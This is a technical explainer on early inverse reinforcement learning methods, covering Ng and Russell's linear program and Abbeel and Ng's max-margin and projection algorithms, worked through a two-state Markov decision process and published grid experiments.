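# Maximum-margin and projection methods for inverse reinforcement learning: what they assume about states, rewards and the expert

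## Decision processes, rewards and the inverse problem

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward function, which gives each situation a numerical score, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward function from observed behaviour. That behaviour usually comes from a person or program that does the task well, called the expert.

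Maximum-margin and projection methods are early answers to the inverse problem, and four papers between 2000 and 2007 set out their main versions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a reward under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives by as large a margin as possible. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept that search as an inner step, but their goal was a way of acting that performs about as well as the expert's. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, learned costs that make a route planner reproduce example routes. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, recast the task as a game whose solution can outperform the expert.

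The usual motive for inverse reinforcement learning is that people find it easier to demonstrate good behaviour than to specify a reward for it. Abbeel and Ng use the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane, distance from the kerb and other factors, and a reward function needs an exact weight for each. They say they can drive competently but could not confidently specify those weights. They report that, in practice, engineers adjust a reward by hand until the machine does what they want. Ratliff and colleagues describe the same manual work in mobile robotics, where someone has to convert sensor readings into a cost for each patch of ground. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a car merging onto a freeway receives a reward of +1 for matching the speed of traffic. This first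 attempt leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, so the designer has to tune it.

### The Markov decision process

All four papers model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the probability of each next state given the current state and action), a start distribution, a discount factor γ and a reward function R. The reward may depend on the state alone, on the state and the action, or on the next state as well. Abbeel and Ng use R(s), a reward for being in state s, and note that their algorithms also apply to rewards for state-action pairs.

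A policy, written π, is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. Its value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

V(π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, excluding 1. A reward received t steps from the start is multiplied by γᵗ, so early rewards count more than later ones and the infinite sum stays finite.

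A two-state MDP is enough to compare the methods on the same numbers. Its states are A and B, and its two actions, stay and switch, always work. The process starts in A, and γ is 0.9. If the reward is 1 for each step in A and 0 for each step in B, an agent that stays in A collects a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

"Optimal" has two meanings in this literature. *Markov Decision Processes* (Szepesvári, 2023) gives the standard definition, under which an optimal policy does at least as well as every other policy from every state. Syed and Schapire require only that the policy do best on average over the start distribution. In the two-state example, consider two policies that both stay in A but differ in B, where one stays and the other switches back to A. Starting from A, both earn 10, so both are optimal in Syed and Schapire's sense. Starting from B, the policy that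 stays earns 0 and the one that switches earns 0.9 × 10 = 9, so only the second is optimal in Szepesvári's sense. The difference matters for IRL because an expert who never enters B provides no evidence of what it would do there.

### The inverse problem

In the inverse problem, the learner has the whole MDP except for the reward. Abbeel and Ng write this as MDP\R. The learner also has the expert's behaviour, either as a complete policy or, in what Ng and Russell call the more realistic case, as a finite set of trajectories, which record the states the expert passed through. The learner must therefore know the transition probabilities, which is easy on a grid or in a simulator but much harder on a road. Syed and Schapire sketch an extension for when they are unknown.

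Arora and Doshi define inverse reinforcement learning as finding the reward that best explains the expert's policy or trajectories. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as best, because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Even a reward of zero everywhere does, since it makes every policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Each method therefore needs its own criterion for choosing among rewards.

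Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solves the ordinary, forward problem repeatedly as part of solving the inverse one. It generates a candidate reward, finds a good policy for it, compares that policy with the expert's behavior, and then generates another reward. The methods of Syed and Schapire and of Ratliff and colleagues have a similar loop. Each pass needs a forward solver, meaning a planning or reinforcement learning routine that finds a good policy for a given reward.

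### Features and feature expectations

A separate unknown reward for every state soon becomes too much to learn from a few trajectories. The common remedy is to describe states by features, a list φ(s) of k known numbers, and to assume a linear reward:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

The designer supplies the features and leaves the weights w unknown. In Abbeel and Ng's driving task, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another, and a second whether it is in the middle lane. A feature can also summarize a long history. The Gradient's 2018 explainer *Learning from humans* gives the example of using a car's average speed in place of its position at every moment. This approach assumes that people can usually name what matters in a task even when they cannot weigh those things against each other.

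The feature expectations of a policy, written μ(π), are the expected discounted sum of its features: μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗφ(s_t)]. Syed and Schapire find the name somewhat misleading, and they have a point, since the entries are running totals and not averages. With features between 0 and 1, each entry lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The value of a policy then follows in one line:

V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(s_t)] = w · E[Σ γᵗφ(s_t)] = w·μ(π)

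The weights are the same at every step, so they can be taken outside the sum and the expectation. Under any given linear reward, a policy's value therefore depends only on its k feature expectations. Two policies with equal feature expectations have the same value under every w, including the expert's unknown w. Abbeel and Ng's method relies on this fact.

In the two-state example each state gets one indicator feature, so φ(A) = (1, 0) and φ(B) = (0, 1). The weights then simply list the reward of A and the reward of B, and the linear form excludes no reward that depends on the state alone. The feature expectations are discounted counts of visits:

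| Policy | States visited | μ(π) | Value if w = (1, 0) | Value if w = (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | A, A, A, A, … | (10, 0) | 10 | 6 |
| Go to B and remain | A, B, B, B, … | (1, 9) | 1 | 4.2 |
| Always switch | A, B, A, B, … | (5.26, 4.74) | 5.26 | 5.05 |

An agent that goes to B and stays there spends one undiscounted step in A and then accumulates 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 in B. An agent that always switches is in A at every even step, which gives 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26, and in B at every odd step, which gives 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74. Each pair sums to 10 because the agent is always in exactly one of the two states, so all three points lie on a straight line.

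The learner rarely knows the expert's own vector, μ_E, and has to estimate it by adding up discounted features along each trajectory and averaging over trajectories. Real trajectories end, but discounting makes the loss small. For an expert who stays in A, the total after 50 steps is already 9.95 out of 10. (A warning about notation: Ratliff and colleagues use μ for the visit counts of state-action pairs, and Fμ, with F a matrix of features, for the feature expectations.)

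### The margin

The margin is the amount by which the expert's value exceeds that of competing policies under a given reward. The idea comes from the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two sets of labelled points with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Abbeel and Ng label the expert's feature expectations +1 and those of other policies −1, and the direction perpendicular to the widest-gap boundary gives the reward weights. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes these weights as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from every policy found so far.

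Suppose the expert in the example stays in A. Under w = (1, 0), the next-best policy is to always switch, and the margin is 10 − 5.26 = 4.74. Under w = (0.6, 0.4), staying in A is still best, but the margin shrinks to 6 − 5.05 = 0.95. Of the two, a maximum-margin method would therefore choose w = (1, 0). Multiplying all weights by ten also multiplies every margin by ten, so margins can be compared only if the method fixes the scale of the weights. Abbeel and Ng do this by limiting the length of w to 1.

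### Three aims

Some people use these methods to recover the reward itself. Ng and Russell mention working out what reward a natural system optimises, and course slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and songbird vocalisation as examples. In such cases the reward is the finding, and there is no need to build an agent that reproduces the behaviour.

Apprenticeship learning has the more practical aim of performing about as well as the expert on the expert's unknown reward. Syed and Schapire state this as finding a policy π with V(π) ≥ V(π_E) − ε, where π_E is the expert's policy and ε is a small tolerance. Abbeel and Ng say that their guarantee covers only performance, and that the weights their algorithm computes along the way need not be the expert's.

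Ratliff and colleagues want to reproduce the expert's behaviour. They measure failure by a loss, such as the number of states on the planned path that the expert did not visit, and they take no position on whether a true reward underlies the examples. They still learn a reward, in the form of costs (negative rewards), because a planner can apply it to a new map with a new goal, where copying the old path would be useless.

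Even with two states, a learner can achieve one of these aims without achieving another. Suppose the true reward is 1 in A and 0 in B, and the expert is a poor one who always switches states and so earns 5.26. A learner that stays in A earns 10, so it clearly succeeds on performance but fails to reproduce the expert's behaviour. Now suppose the reward is 0.5 in both states. Every policy then earns 5, so a learner that moves to B and stays there performs exactly as well as an expert who stays in A, though they share no state after the start.

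Recovering the reward exactly would be the strongest of the three results, at least for a learner with a good forward solver. Such a learner could match or beat the expert, even after the environment changed. Arora and Doshi observe that a slight change in the transition probabilities can make a learned policy unusable while the reward still applies. If the two-state process started in B, a record of an expert staying in A would not show which action to take there, but a planner with the reward (1, 0) would switch to A at once.

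The choice of aim also determines what counts as a fair test, and Arora and Doshi find problems with all the obvious measures. The distance between the learned reward and the true one is misleading, because adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change the optimal policy. For example, the rewards (1, 0) and (3, 2) are far apart but lead to the same behaviour. Rewards that are almost identical can also lead to opposite behaviour, as (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) do. Counting the states where learner and expert choose differently can mislead too, since a single wrong action in a crucial state may ruin the task. Arora and Doshi favour the difference in value between the two policies under the true reward. This is a sensible measure of performance, but it requires knowing the true reward, so researchers can use it only on test problems where they wrote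 the reward themselves.

The four papers differ in their inputs and outputs as well as in their assumptions:

| View | Takes as input | Returns | States | Reward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell | Transition model; the expert's full policy or sampled trajectories | A reward function | Finite, or potentially infinite with features | A table of values, or linear in features | Optimal |
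| Abbeel and Ng | MDP without reward; features; trajectories | Policies, or a random mixture of them, that perform close to the expert | Finite | Linear in known features, at least approximately | Tries to maximise the reward, perhaps without succeeding |
| Syed and Schapire | MDP without reward; features; trajectories if there are any | A random mixture of policies, about as good as the expert or better | Finite | Linear, with weights that are never negative | May be far from optimal, or absent |
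| Ratliff and colleagues | Several MDPs with features, each with an example path or policy; a loss | Weights that turn features into costs for a planner | Discrete | Linear in the basic version; need not correspond to any true reward | A model to imitate |

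## Choosing the reward that best separates an optimal policy from the rest

Ng and Russell begin with the easiest version of the inverse problem. The MDP has finitely many states, and the learner knows every transition probability and the expert's whole policy, including what the expert would do in states it never enters. They assume this policy is optimal and want to find the reward function itself. One of their reasons, quoted in The Gradient, is that a reward describes a task more succinctly than a policy does.

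### The test for optimality

To test whether a policy is optimal, it is enough to look at one-step departures from it. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a once in state s and then going back to the expert's policy:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is what the expert earns from s′ onwards. By the Bellman optimality condition, a standard result in dynamic programming, the expert's policy is optimal exactly when the expert's own action has the highest Q in every state. (This is the stricter of the two meanings of "optimal", the one that covers every state and not only the start.)

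*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, shows that the reward R(s) cancels out of any comparison between actions because it is the same whichever action the agent takes. The positive factor γ cancels too. The expert's action must therefore lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to.

Matrices state this for all states at once. Let R and V be lists with one entry per state, holding the rewards and the expert's values. Let Pₐ be the table of transition probabilities under action a, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. The expert may take different actions in different states, but one can relabel the actions state by state so that the expert's choice always has the number 1. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, note that this loses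 no generality. The condition is then

P₁V ≥ PₐV for every other action a

with the inequality holding in each row. V itself depends on the unknown reward. Since the expert's values satisfy V = R + γP₁V, it follows that V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists because γ is below 1. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

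R is the only unknown here, so the condition is a list of N(m − 1) linear inequalities on the rewards, where N is the number of states and m is the number of actions.

Suppose that in the two-state example the expert goes from A to B and remains there. Its policy is to switch in A and stay in B, so action 1 leads to B from either state and the other action leads to A from either state. The expert's values are V(A) = R_A + 9R_B and V(B) = 10R_B. In both states the test asks whether V(B) is at least V(A), and 10R_B ≥ R_A + 9R_B reduces to

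R_B ≥ R_A

So the expert is optimal exactly when B pays at least as much as A, which is what one would have guessed.

### The feasible set and its degenerate members

The rewards that pass the test form the feasible set. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with being the first to notice how many rewards this set contains. The zero reward always belongs to it, since the inequalities become 0 ≥ 0. So does any constant reward, because when every state has the same reward, it makes no difference where an action leads. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) makes the practical objection that such rewards, though feasible in theory, fail to separate the expert's policy from any other.

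Many feasible rewards would remain even without the constant ones. A feasible reward stays feasible if we multiply it by a positive number or add a constant to it. The sum of two feasible rewards is also feasible, because the inequalities are linear with zero on the right-hand side. In the example, the feasible set is half of the plane.

Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one replaces ≥ with > and excludes the zero reward. But Vaidyanath, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of Ng and Russell's paper, explains that rewards arbitrarily close to zero would still pass. In the example, (0, 0.000001) passes the strict test. This is only (0, 1) on a smaller scale, so the objection is partly about units. A more serious problem is that the strict test gives no way to choose among the remaining rewards.

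For some experts, the feasible set is too small to be useful. If the expert always switches, the test requires V(B) ≥ V(A) in A and V(A) ≥ V(B) in B. Both hold only if the two values are equal, which means R_A = R_B. The same is true if the expert always stays, so no informative reward makes either policy optimal from every state.

This shows how much Ng and Russell require by assuming that the whole policy is known. Suppose a learner has watched an expert start in A and stay there. The learner cannot tell from this what the expert would do if put in B, but the set of feasible rewards depends on it. If the expert would return to A, every reward with R_A ≥ R_B is feasible, but if it would stay in B, only constant rewards are.

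### The linear program

To pick one reward from the feasible set, Ng and Russell add a criterion, which they present as a set of "natural heuristics" and do not derive from any principle. With the signs arranged for a maximum, the program that Zhu and colleagues give is:

- Maximise Σᵢ minₐ [(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R]ᵢ − λ Σᵢ |Rᵢ|, where i runs over states and a over the actions other than the expert's
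- subject to (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every such action a
- and −R_max ≤ Rᵢ ≤ R_max for every state i

The square bracket measures how much better the expert's action is than action a in state i, judged by the states that follow. Taking the minimum over a leaves the gap to the next-best action, and the program adds these gaps up over all states. A reward with large gaps is one under which a single departure from the expert's policy would be expensive. (The actual loss is γ times the gap, but a common factor of this kind only changes the scale on which one sets λ.)

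Ng and Russell's criterion adds up the gaps in individual states, so its total can differ from the margin between whole policies from the start state. Under the reward (−1, 1), for instance, the expert that goes to B has V(A) = 8 and V(B) = 10, so the gap is 2 in each state and the total is 4. From the start state, the same expert beats the policy of always switching by 8 − (−0.53) = 8.53. The criterion also gives a state that the expert never visits as much weight as one it visits constantly.

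*Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024) sums the gaps between the expert's action and all other actions, which can favor a different reward than comparing the expert's action with only the next-best one. Suppose there are three alternatives in some state, and one reward produces gaps of 0, 10 and 10 while another produces 5, 5 and 5. The sum is larger for the first reward, although under it one alternative is as good as the expert's action. The minimum gap is larger for the second, under which the expert's action is better than every alternative.

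The inequality constraints keep the expert's policy optimal. Without them, the program could return a reward that makes the expert's action suboptimal in one state if that produced larger gaps in other states.

The bound R_max fixes the scale of the rewards, as Abbeel and Ng's limit on the length of w does. Without it there would be no maximum. Zhu and colleagues say that users can set the bound to any positive number, since it does not affect which states get a nonzero reward.

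The remaining term is the penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards (the L1 norm). It favors simple rewards, meaning small ones that are zero in most states. Roughly speaking, each unit of reward in a state subtracts λ from the objective, so a state gets a nonzero reward only if each unit adds more than λ to the gaps. A tutorial, *[RL] Inverse Reinforcement Learning (IRL)* (2024), gives the opposite explanation, that the penalty guards against rewards that are large in a few states and small in the rest. However, an L1 penalty tends to produce such rewards.

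A reward that is simple in this sense can be hard to learn from, because an agent that learns by trial and error may explore for a long time before it finds the only state with a nonzero reward. Vaidyanath reports that Ng and Russell wanted future work to look for rewards that are easy to learn from as well as simple.

The minimum and the absolute values are not linear, but auxiliary variables can replace them. For the minimum, one adds a variable for each state and requires it to be no larger than any of the gaps there. Maximising then makes the variable equal to the smallest gap. The result is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

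Zhu and colleagues see this as the method's main advantage. They say that most later formulations of IRL are nonconvex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum and convergence is not always guaranteed. A linear program is convex, so any optimum the solver finds is a global one. They consider this important in psychology and neuroscience, where researchers may base further experiments on an estimated reward and need to reproduce it. But a solver can find the exact optimum of a heuristic criterion every time and still return a reward that bears little relation to the expert's.

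### What the program returns in the example

For the expert who goes to B and remains, the gap is R_B − R_A in each of the two states. With rewards between −1 and 1, the objective is

2(R_B − R_A) − λ(|R_A| + |R_B|)

Raising R_B from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the gaps and increases the penalty by λ. Lowering R_A from 0 to −1 does the same. The best reward is therefore (−1, 1) if λ is below 2 and (0, 0) if λ is above 2. At exactly 2, all feasible rewards with R_A ≤ 0 ≤ R_B tie for the best.

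The sudden jump is typical. Vaidyanath reports that Ng and Russell claim λ has a critical value, above which the program returns a reward of zero and below which the reward stays well away from zero. On this view, the best setting is just under the critical value, where the reward is as simple as it can be without being zero. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for a value of λ at which zero becomes optimal, and it gives 2 in the example. In practice they find the threshold by bisection. They solve the program, raise λ if the answer is nonzero or lower it if the answer is zero, and halve the interval each time.

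However, setting λ just under 2 does not make the reward in the example any sparser. The program still returns (−1, 1), which is nonzero in both states. Zhu and colleagues let the user require nonnegative rewards when there is reason to, and with rewards between 0 and 1 the program returns (0, 1), which is sparser. An agent would behave identically under the two rewards, since doubling (0, 1) and subtracting 1 from each entry gives (−1, 1). Someone studying an animal might interpret them differently, because the animal dislikes A under (−1, 1) and is indifferent to it under (0, 1), but this difference comes entirely from the bounds.

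For the expert who always switches, only constant rewards are feasible. All the gaps are therefore zero, and the penalty pushes the constant to zero for any positive λ. The solver still reports success, so a user who gets a zero reward cannot immediately tell whether λ is too high or whether no informative reward fits the expert.

Ng and Russell acknowledge that other heuristics are possible, as The Gradient notes, and later work has kept the inequalities but changed the rule for choosing among rewards. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the idea as a soft-margin quadratic program, which lets the expert fall short of the required margin but penalises the shortfall. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework* instead adds trajectories from a policy known to be worse than the expert's and maximises the difference in reward between the two.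 If the worse policy in the two-state example is to stay in A, that difference is 9(R_B − R_A), which again leads to (−1, 1). The advantage is that the margin is based on actual bad behaviour, but someone has to supply examples of it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao and colleagues, 2021) addresses the separate question of how far any evidence of optimal behaviour can narrow the feasible set.

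### Tests on grids

Ng and Russell tried their algorithms on small problems, some with finitely many states and some continuous. Their best-known test uses a grid. As *Behavior Pattern Recognition using A New Representation Model* (2013) describes it, an agent starts on one square and moves towards a destination square, and the learner has to recover the reward from the agent's movements. The Gradient reproduces two of Ng and Russell's figures, one showing a true reward that is nonzero in a single square and the other showing the estimated reward becoming simpler as λ rises. This demonstrates that the program behaves as intended, but the test is an easy one, because a penalty that favours rewards in few states should do well when the true reward is in one state.

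Zhu and colleagues ran the same linear program on a larger, 16-by-16 grid. The agent could move in four directions or stay, and on each step it had a 10% chance of moving at random instead. They computed the optimal policy for a known reward, gave that policy to the program with λ = 2 and R_max = 100, and compared the recovered reward with the true one. The program has 256 unknown rewards and 1,024 optimality inequalities, and it took 1.65 seconds to solve. They believe that other IRL methods generally need minutes on a problem of this size.

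The cosine similarity between the true and recovered rewards was 0.85, where 1 means they point in the same direction. This value is hard to interpret because scaling a reward doesn't affect the similarity, but adding a constant does. The rewards (0, 1) and (−1, 1) from the two-state example have a similarity of only 0.71, even though they are equivalent for practical purposes.

They also found that the optimal action under the recovered reward matched the expert's in 94% of states, or all but about 15 squares. The constraints force the expert's policy to be optimal under whatever reward the program returns, so the mismatches are probably ties. In those squares, the expert's action is presumably one of several equally good ones (or its value differs from the best by no more than the solver's rounding error), and the planner happened to pick another. If so, the recovered reward is consistent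 with the expert's action there but does not separate it from the alternatives, as maximising the gaps was meant to do.

The expert in their second experiment is a "greedy snake" that chases a reward around a 48 × 48 grid. Each time it collects the reward, a new one appears somewhere else. Over 2,022 actions, the reward moved 48 times. The snake may go left from a square at one time and right from it at another, so no single informative reward makes its overall behaviour optimal. Zhu and colleagues say that the original program is then infeasible or has only the zero reward as a solution.

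They cut the trajectory into segments at the moments when the reward moved and solved a separate program for each, applying the optimality inequalities only to the squares visited in that segment. In every segment, the correct square had the highest estimated reward, and the estimated rewards predicted 94% of the snake's actions. They supplied the times when the reward moved, which a researcher watching a real animal would have to work out. The experiment resembles one of Ng and Russell's plans, as listed by Vaidyanath, which was to search for rewards that are consistent within particular regions of the state space when the behaviour as a whole is far from optimal.

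### Learning from trajectories

Ng and Russell describe three algorithms. The first is a linear program for finite state spaces, and the second adapts it to infinite ones by using features and sampled states. The third is for cases where only recorded trajectories are available, so it does not need the transition matrices. According to Vaidyanath, it instead needs a reward linear in known features, the ability to simulate any policy, a forward solver, and a single start state. The single start state is little restriction, since a designer can add an artificial state that leads to the real starting states with the right probabilities.

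The algorithm builds up a list of rival policies and looks for weights under which the expert beats them:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations from its trajectories. Put one randomly chosen policy on the list of rivals and estimate its feature expectations by simulation.
2. Choose the weights w that maximise Σ p(V(π_E) − V(πᵢ)), where the sum runs over the rivals πᵢ and V is the estimated value from the start state. Each weight has to lie between −1 and 1.
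3. Run the forward solver on the new reward w·φ(s) and add the policy it finds to the list.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the result is satisfactory.

Each estimated value is w times an estimated vector of feature expectations, so choosing the weights is still a linear program. The function p leaves positive numbers unchanged and doubles negative ones, so a shortfall in the expert's value relative to another policy's counts twice as much as an equal lead. The expert need not be optimal for the chosen reward, but the objective includes a penalty when it is not.

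For the expert who goes from A to B and stays there, the algorithm finishes almost at once. Suppose the random policy is to stay in A. The difference in feature expectations is (1, 9) − (10, 0) = (−9, 9), so the best weights are (−1, 1), and the forward solver then finds the expert's policy.

The expert who always switches shows why p doubles losses. Let d be the amount by which B's weight exceeds A's. This expert beats the policy of staying in A by 4.74d, so the first round makes d as large as possible and returns (−1, 1). The forward solver then returns the policy of going to B and staying there, which beats the expert by 4.26d. Without the doubling, the gain of 4.74d would exceed the loss of 4.26d, and the second round would keep (−1, 1), even though the expert is not optimal under that reward. With the doubling, the total is about −3.8d, which is negative for any positive d. A negative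 d is no better, because staying in A then beats the expert. The program therefore sets d to zero and returns a constant reward, the only kind that makes always switching optimal.

The trajectory algorithm compares values only from the start state, so it requires less of the expert than the whole-policy condition. If the expert starts in A and stays there, the algorithm returns the reward (1, −1), even if the expert would also have stayed in B. The whole-policy program returns zero for an expert that would stay in either state.

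The forward solver must solve a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round, and Ng and Russell let the user decide when the result is good enough. Parr tells his students that the algorithm was "not very practical/efficient" but an important first step.

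## Matching the expert's feature expectations: the max-margin and projection algorithms

Ng and Russell's trajectory algorithm left the user to decide when to stop, and for an expert who always switches states it ended with a constant reward, which doesn't explain the expert's behavior. Abbeel and Ng kept the iterative procedure but used it for apprenticeship learning, where only the learned policy's performance matters, so it is a sign of success when no reward separates the expert from the policies already found.

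### Why matching is enough

Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is w*·φ(s), with features between 0 and 1 and weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. These limits keep the reward in every state between −1 and 1. Suppose the learner has a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's, so that ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε, where ‖x‖ is the ordinary (Euclidean) length of a vector x. Then for any permitted weights w

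|w·μ(π̃) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π̃) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε

The left-hand side is the difference in value between the learner and the expert. The first inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz (the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths). The second holds because the length of w is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is at most 1.

The final bound does not depend on w, so the learner's return is guaranteed to be within ε of the expert's even if the algorithm never finds w*. In the two-state example, an expert with feature expectations (4, 6) and a learner with (4.3, 5.7) are about 0.42 apart, so their returns differ by at most that distance under any permitted reward. If only A gives a reward, of 1, the learner's return is 4.3 and the expert's is 4. If only B does, the learner's return is 5.7 and the expert's is 6.

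A learner can do as well as the expert without matching its feature expectations. If both states gave the same reward, for example, the expert's split of (4, 6) between them would not affect its total reward. But w* is unknown, so the learner cannot determine which differences from the expert would change the reward, and it has to match all the feature expectations. The bound also limits the difference in reward in both directions, so a learner that matches the expert closely cannot do much better than the expert.

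We can also state the argument in terms of the worst case. Among reward weight vectors of length 1, the one least favourable to a policy π points from μ(π) towards μ_E. Under that reward, the expert's lead equals the distance between μ(π) and μ_E, so reducing the distance reduces the learner's largest possible shortfall. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) likewise describes feature matching as minimising a worst case over all linear costs.

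### The loop

The algorithm needs the expert's feature expectations, a forward solver and a way to compute or simulate the feature expectations of any policy. It runs as follows:

1. Pick any policy and work out its feature expectations, μ₀.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert's lead over the best policy on the list is as large as possible. Call this lead t.
3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
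4. Run the forward solver on the reward w·φ(s).
5. Work out the feature expectations of the policy it finds, add the policy to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step, a guess at what the expert might be maximising.

In the version that Abbeel and Ng call max-margin, step 2 is an optimisation over t and w:

- Maximise t
- subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μⱼ + t for every policy j on the list
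- and ‖w‖ ≤ 1

The max-margin algorithm considers only the expert's smallest lead over another policy. Ng and Russell's method sums the leads, so a large lead over a bad policy can offset a small lead over a good one. Because the constraint on the length of w is quadratic, the problem is a quadratic program rather than a linear one, and a support vector machine solver can solve it.

The largest possible t, the margin, is the distance from μ_E to the nearest weighted average of the vectors on the list. When μ_E lies outside the region those averages fill, the best w points from the nearest average to μ_E. When the loop stops with t ≤ ε, some weighted average of the policies found so far has feature expectations within ε of the expert's.

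### Mixed policies

An average of feature expectations is useful only if an agent can act in a way that attains it. Abbeel and Ng use a mixed policy, which draws one policy from the list with given probabilities at the start and follows it throughout. If the probabilities are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the mixture's feature expectations are λ₁μ₁ + λ₂μ₂ + …, because an expectation over the draw is a weighted average.

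The draw has to happen once per trajectory. In the two-state example, an agent that stays in A with probability 1/3 and goes to B for good with probability 2/3 has feature expectations

1/3 × (10, 0) + 2/3 × (1, 9) = (4, 6)

If the agent redrew its policy at every step, it would stay in A with probability only 1/3 each time, and its discounted time there would be 1/(1 − 0.9/3) = 1.43. Its feature expectations would be (1.43, 8.57), far from (4, 6).

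An agent that picks its whole policy at random is odd to deploy. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) showed that the mixture can always be replaced with a single stationary policy, meaning one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. The probability of an action in a state is the discounted number of times the mixture takes that action there, divided by the discounted number of times it visits the state. Both counts are averages over the policies, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture. In the example, the mixture stays in A for a discounted total of 10/3 steps and switches out of A for 2/3 of a step. The stationary policy therefore stays in A with probability (10/3)/4 = 5/6 and, once in B, remains there. Its discounted time in A is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 5/6) = 4, the same as the mixture's. The conversion needs visit counts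 for every state and action, which are easy to compute when the state space is small and the transition probabilities are known.

### The projection version

Abbeel and Ng also give a version that needs no quadratic program inside the loop. It keeps a single point μ̄, which is always a weighted average of the policies found so far and starts at μ₀. In each round the weights are simply the vector from that point to the expert:

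w = μ_E − μ̄

The forward solver finds the best policy for these weights, with feature expectations μ_new. The algorithm then moves μ̄ along the straight line towards μ_new and stops at the point closest to μ_E:

μ̄ ← μ̄ + λ(μ_new − μ̄), where λ = (μ_new − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ_new − μ̄‖²

The formula for λ projects μ_E orthogonally onto that line, which gives the method its name. The remaining distance ‖μ_E − μ̄‖ replaces the margin t in the stopping rule. Each update to the mixture multiplies every old policy's probability by 1 − λ and gives the new policy probability λ.

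Suppose the expert's trajectories in the two-state example give μ_E = (4, 6), and the first policy is to stay in A, with μ₀ = (10, 0). The distance between them is 8.49. The first weights are

w = (4, 6) − (10, 0) = (−6, 6)

This reward penalises A and favours B, so the forward solver returns the policy of going to B and remaining there, with μ_new = (1, 9). The difference μ_new − μ̄ is (−9, 9), and the step is

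λ = (−9, 9)·(−6, 6) / (81 + 81) = 108/162 = 2/3

The new point is (10, 0) + 2/3 × (−9, 9) = (4, 6), which is an exact match after one round. As above, the mixture puts probability 1/3 on staying in A and 2/3 on moving to B.

The next weights would be μ_E − μ̄ = (0, 0), which do not give a usable reward. The last reward the algorithm used, (−6, 6), poorly explains what this expert wants, because under it the expert earns only 12, while the policy of going to B and staying there earns 48. The max-margin version does no better. It solves the same two problems up to the scale of the weights, and its second quadratic program returns a margin of zero, which any weights that are equal for A and B achieve.

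The final weights are zero partly because of this expert's behaviour, since only a reward that is the same in both states makes (4, 6) optimal. But the residual is zero after any exact match, whoever the expert is. If the expert had gone to B and stayed there, the first weights would have been (−9, 9), a sensible reward for that behaviour, and the next ones would again have been zero. The weights in the loop point from the current mixture's feature expectations towards the expert's, and they shrink as the mixture gets closer to the expert.

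### Choosing what to return

When the loop stops, the designer has a list of policies and can use it in two ways. The first is to inspect the policies and pick one that performs acceptably. The mixture closest to the expert is worth at least the expert's value minus ε under every permitted reward, and no mixture is worth more than its best member. At least one policy on the list must therefore meet the same bound under the true reward. By a theorem of Carathéodory, k + 1 policies are always enough to form the closest mixture, so the designer never has to examine more than that. Abbeel and Ng chose policies by inspection in their driving simulation.

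In the example, the designer would compare two policies, staying in A and going to B. If the true reward is 1 in A and 0 in B, staying in A earns 10 and the expert earns 4. If the reward is in B instead, going to B earns 9 and the expert earns 6. One of the two policies beats the expert in either case, but the designer has to judge which one, because the demonstrations don't show it. This is reasonable when people recognise good driving more easily than they can write a reward for it, but less so when the policies differ in ways that are hard to see.

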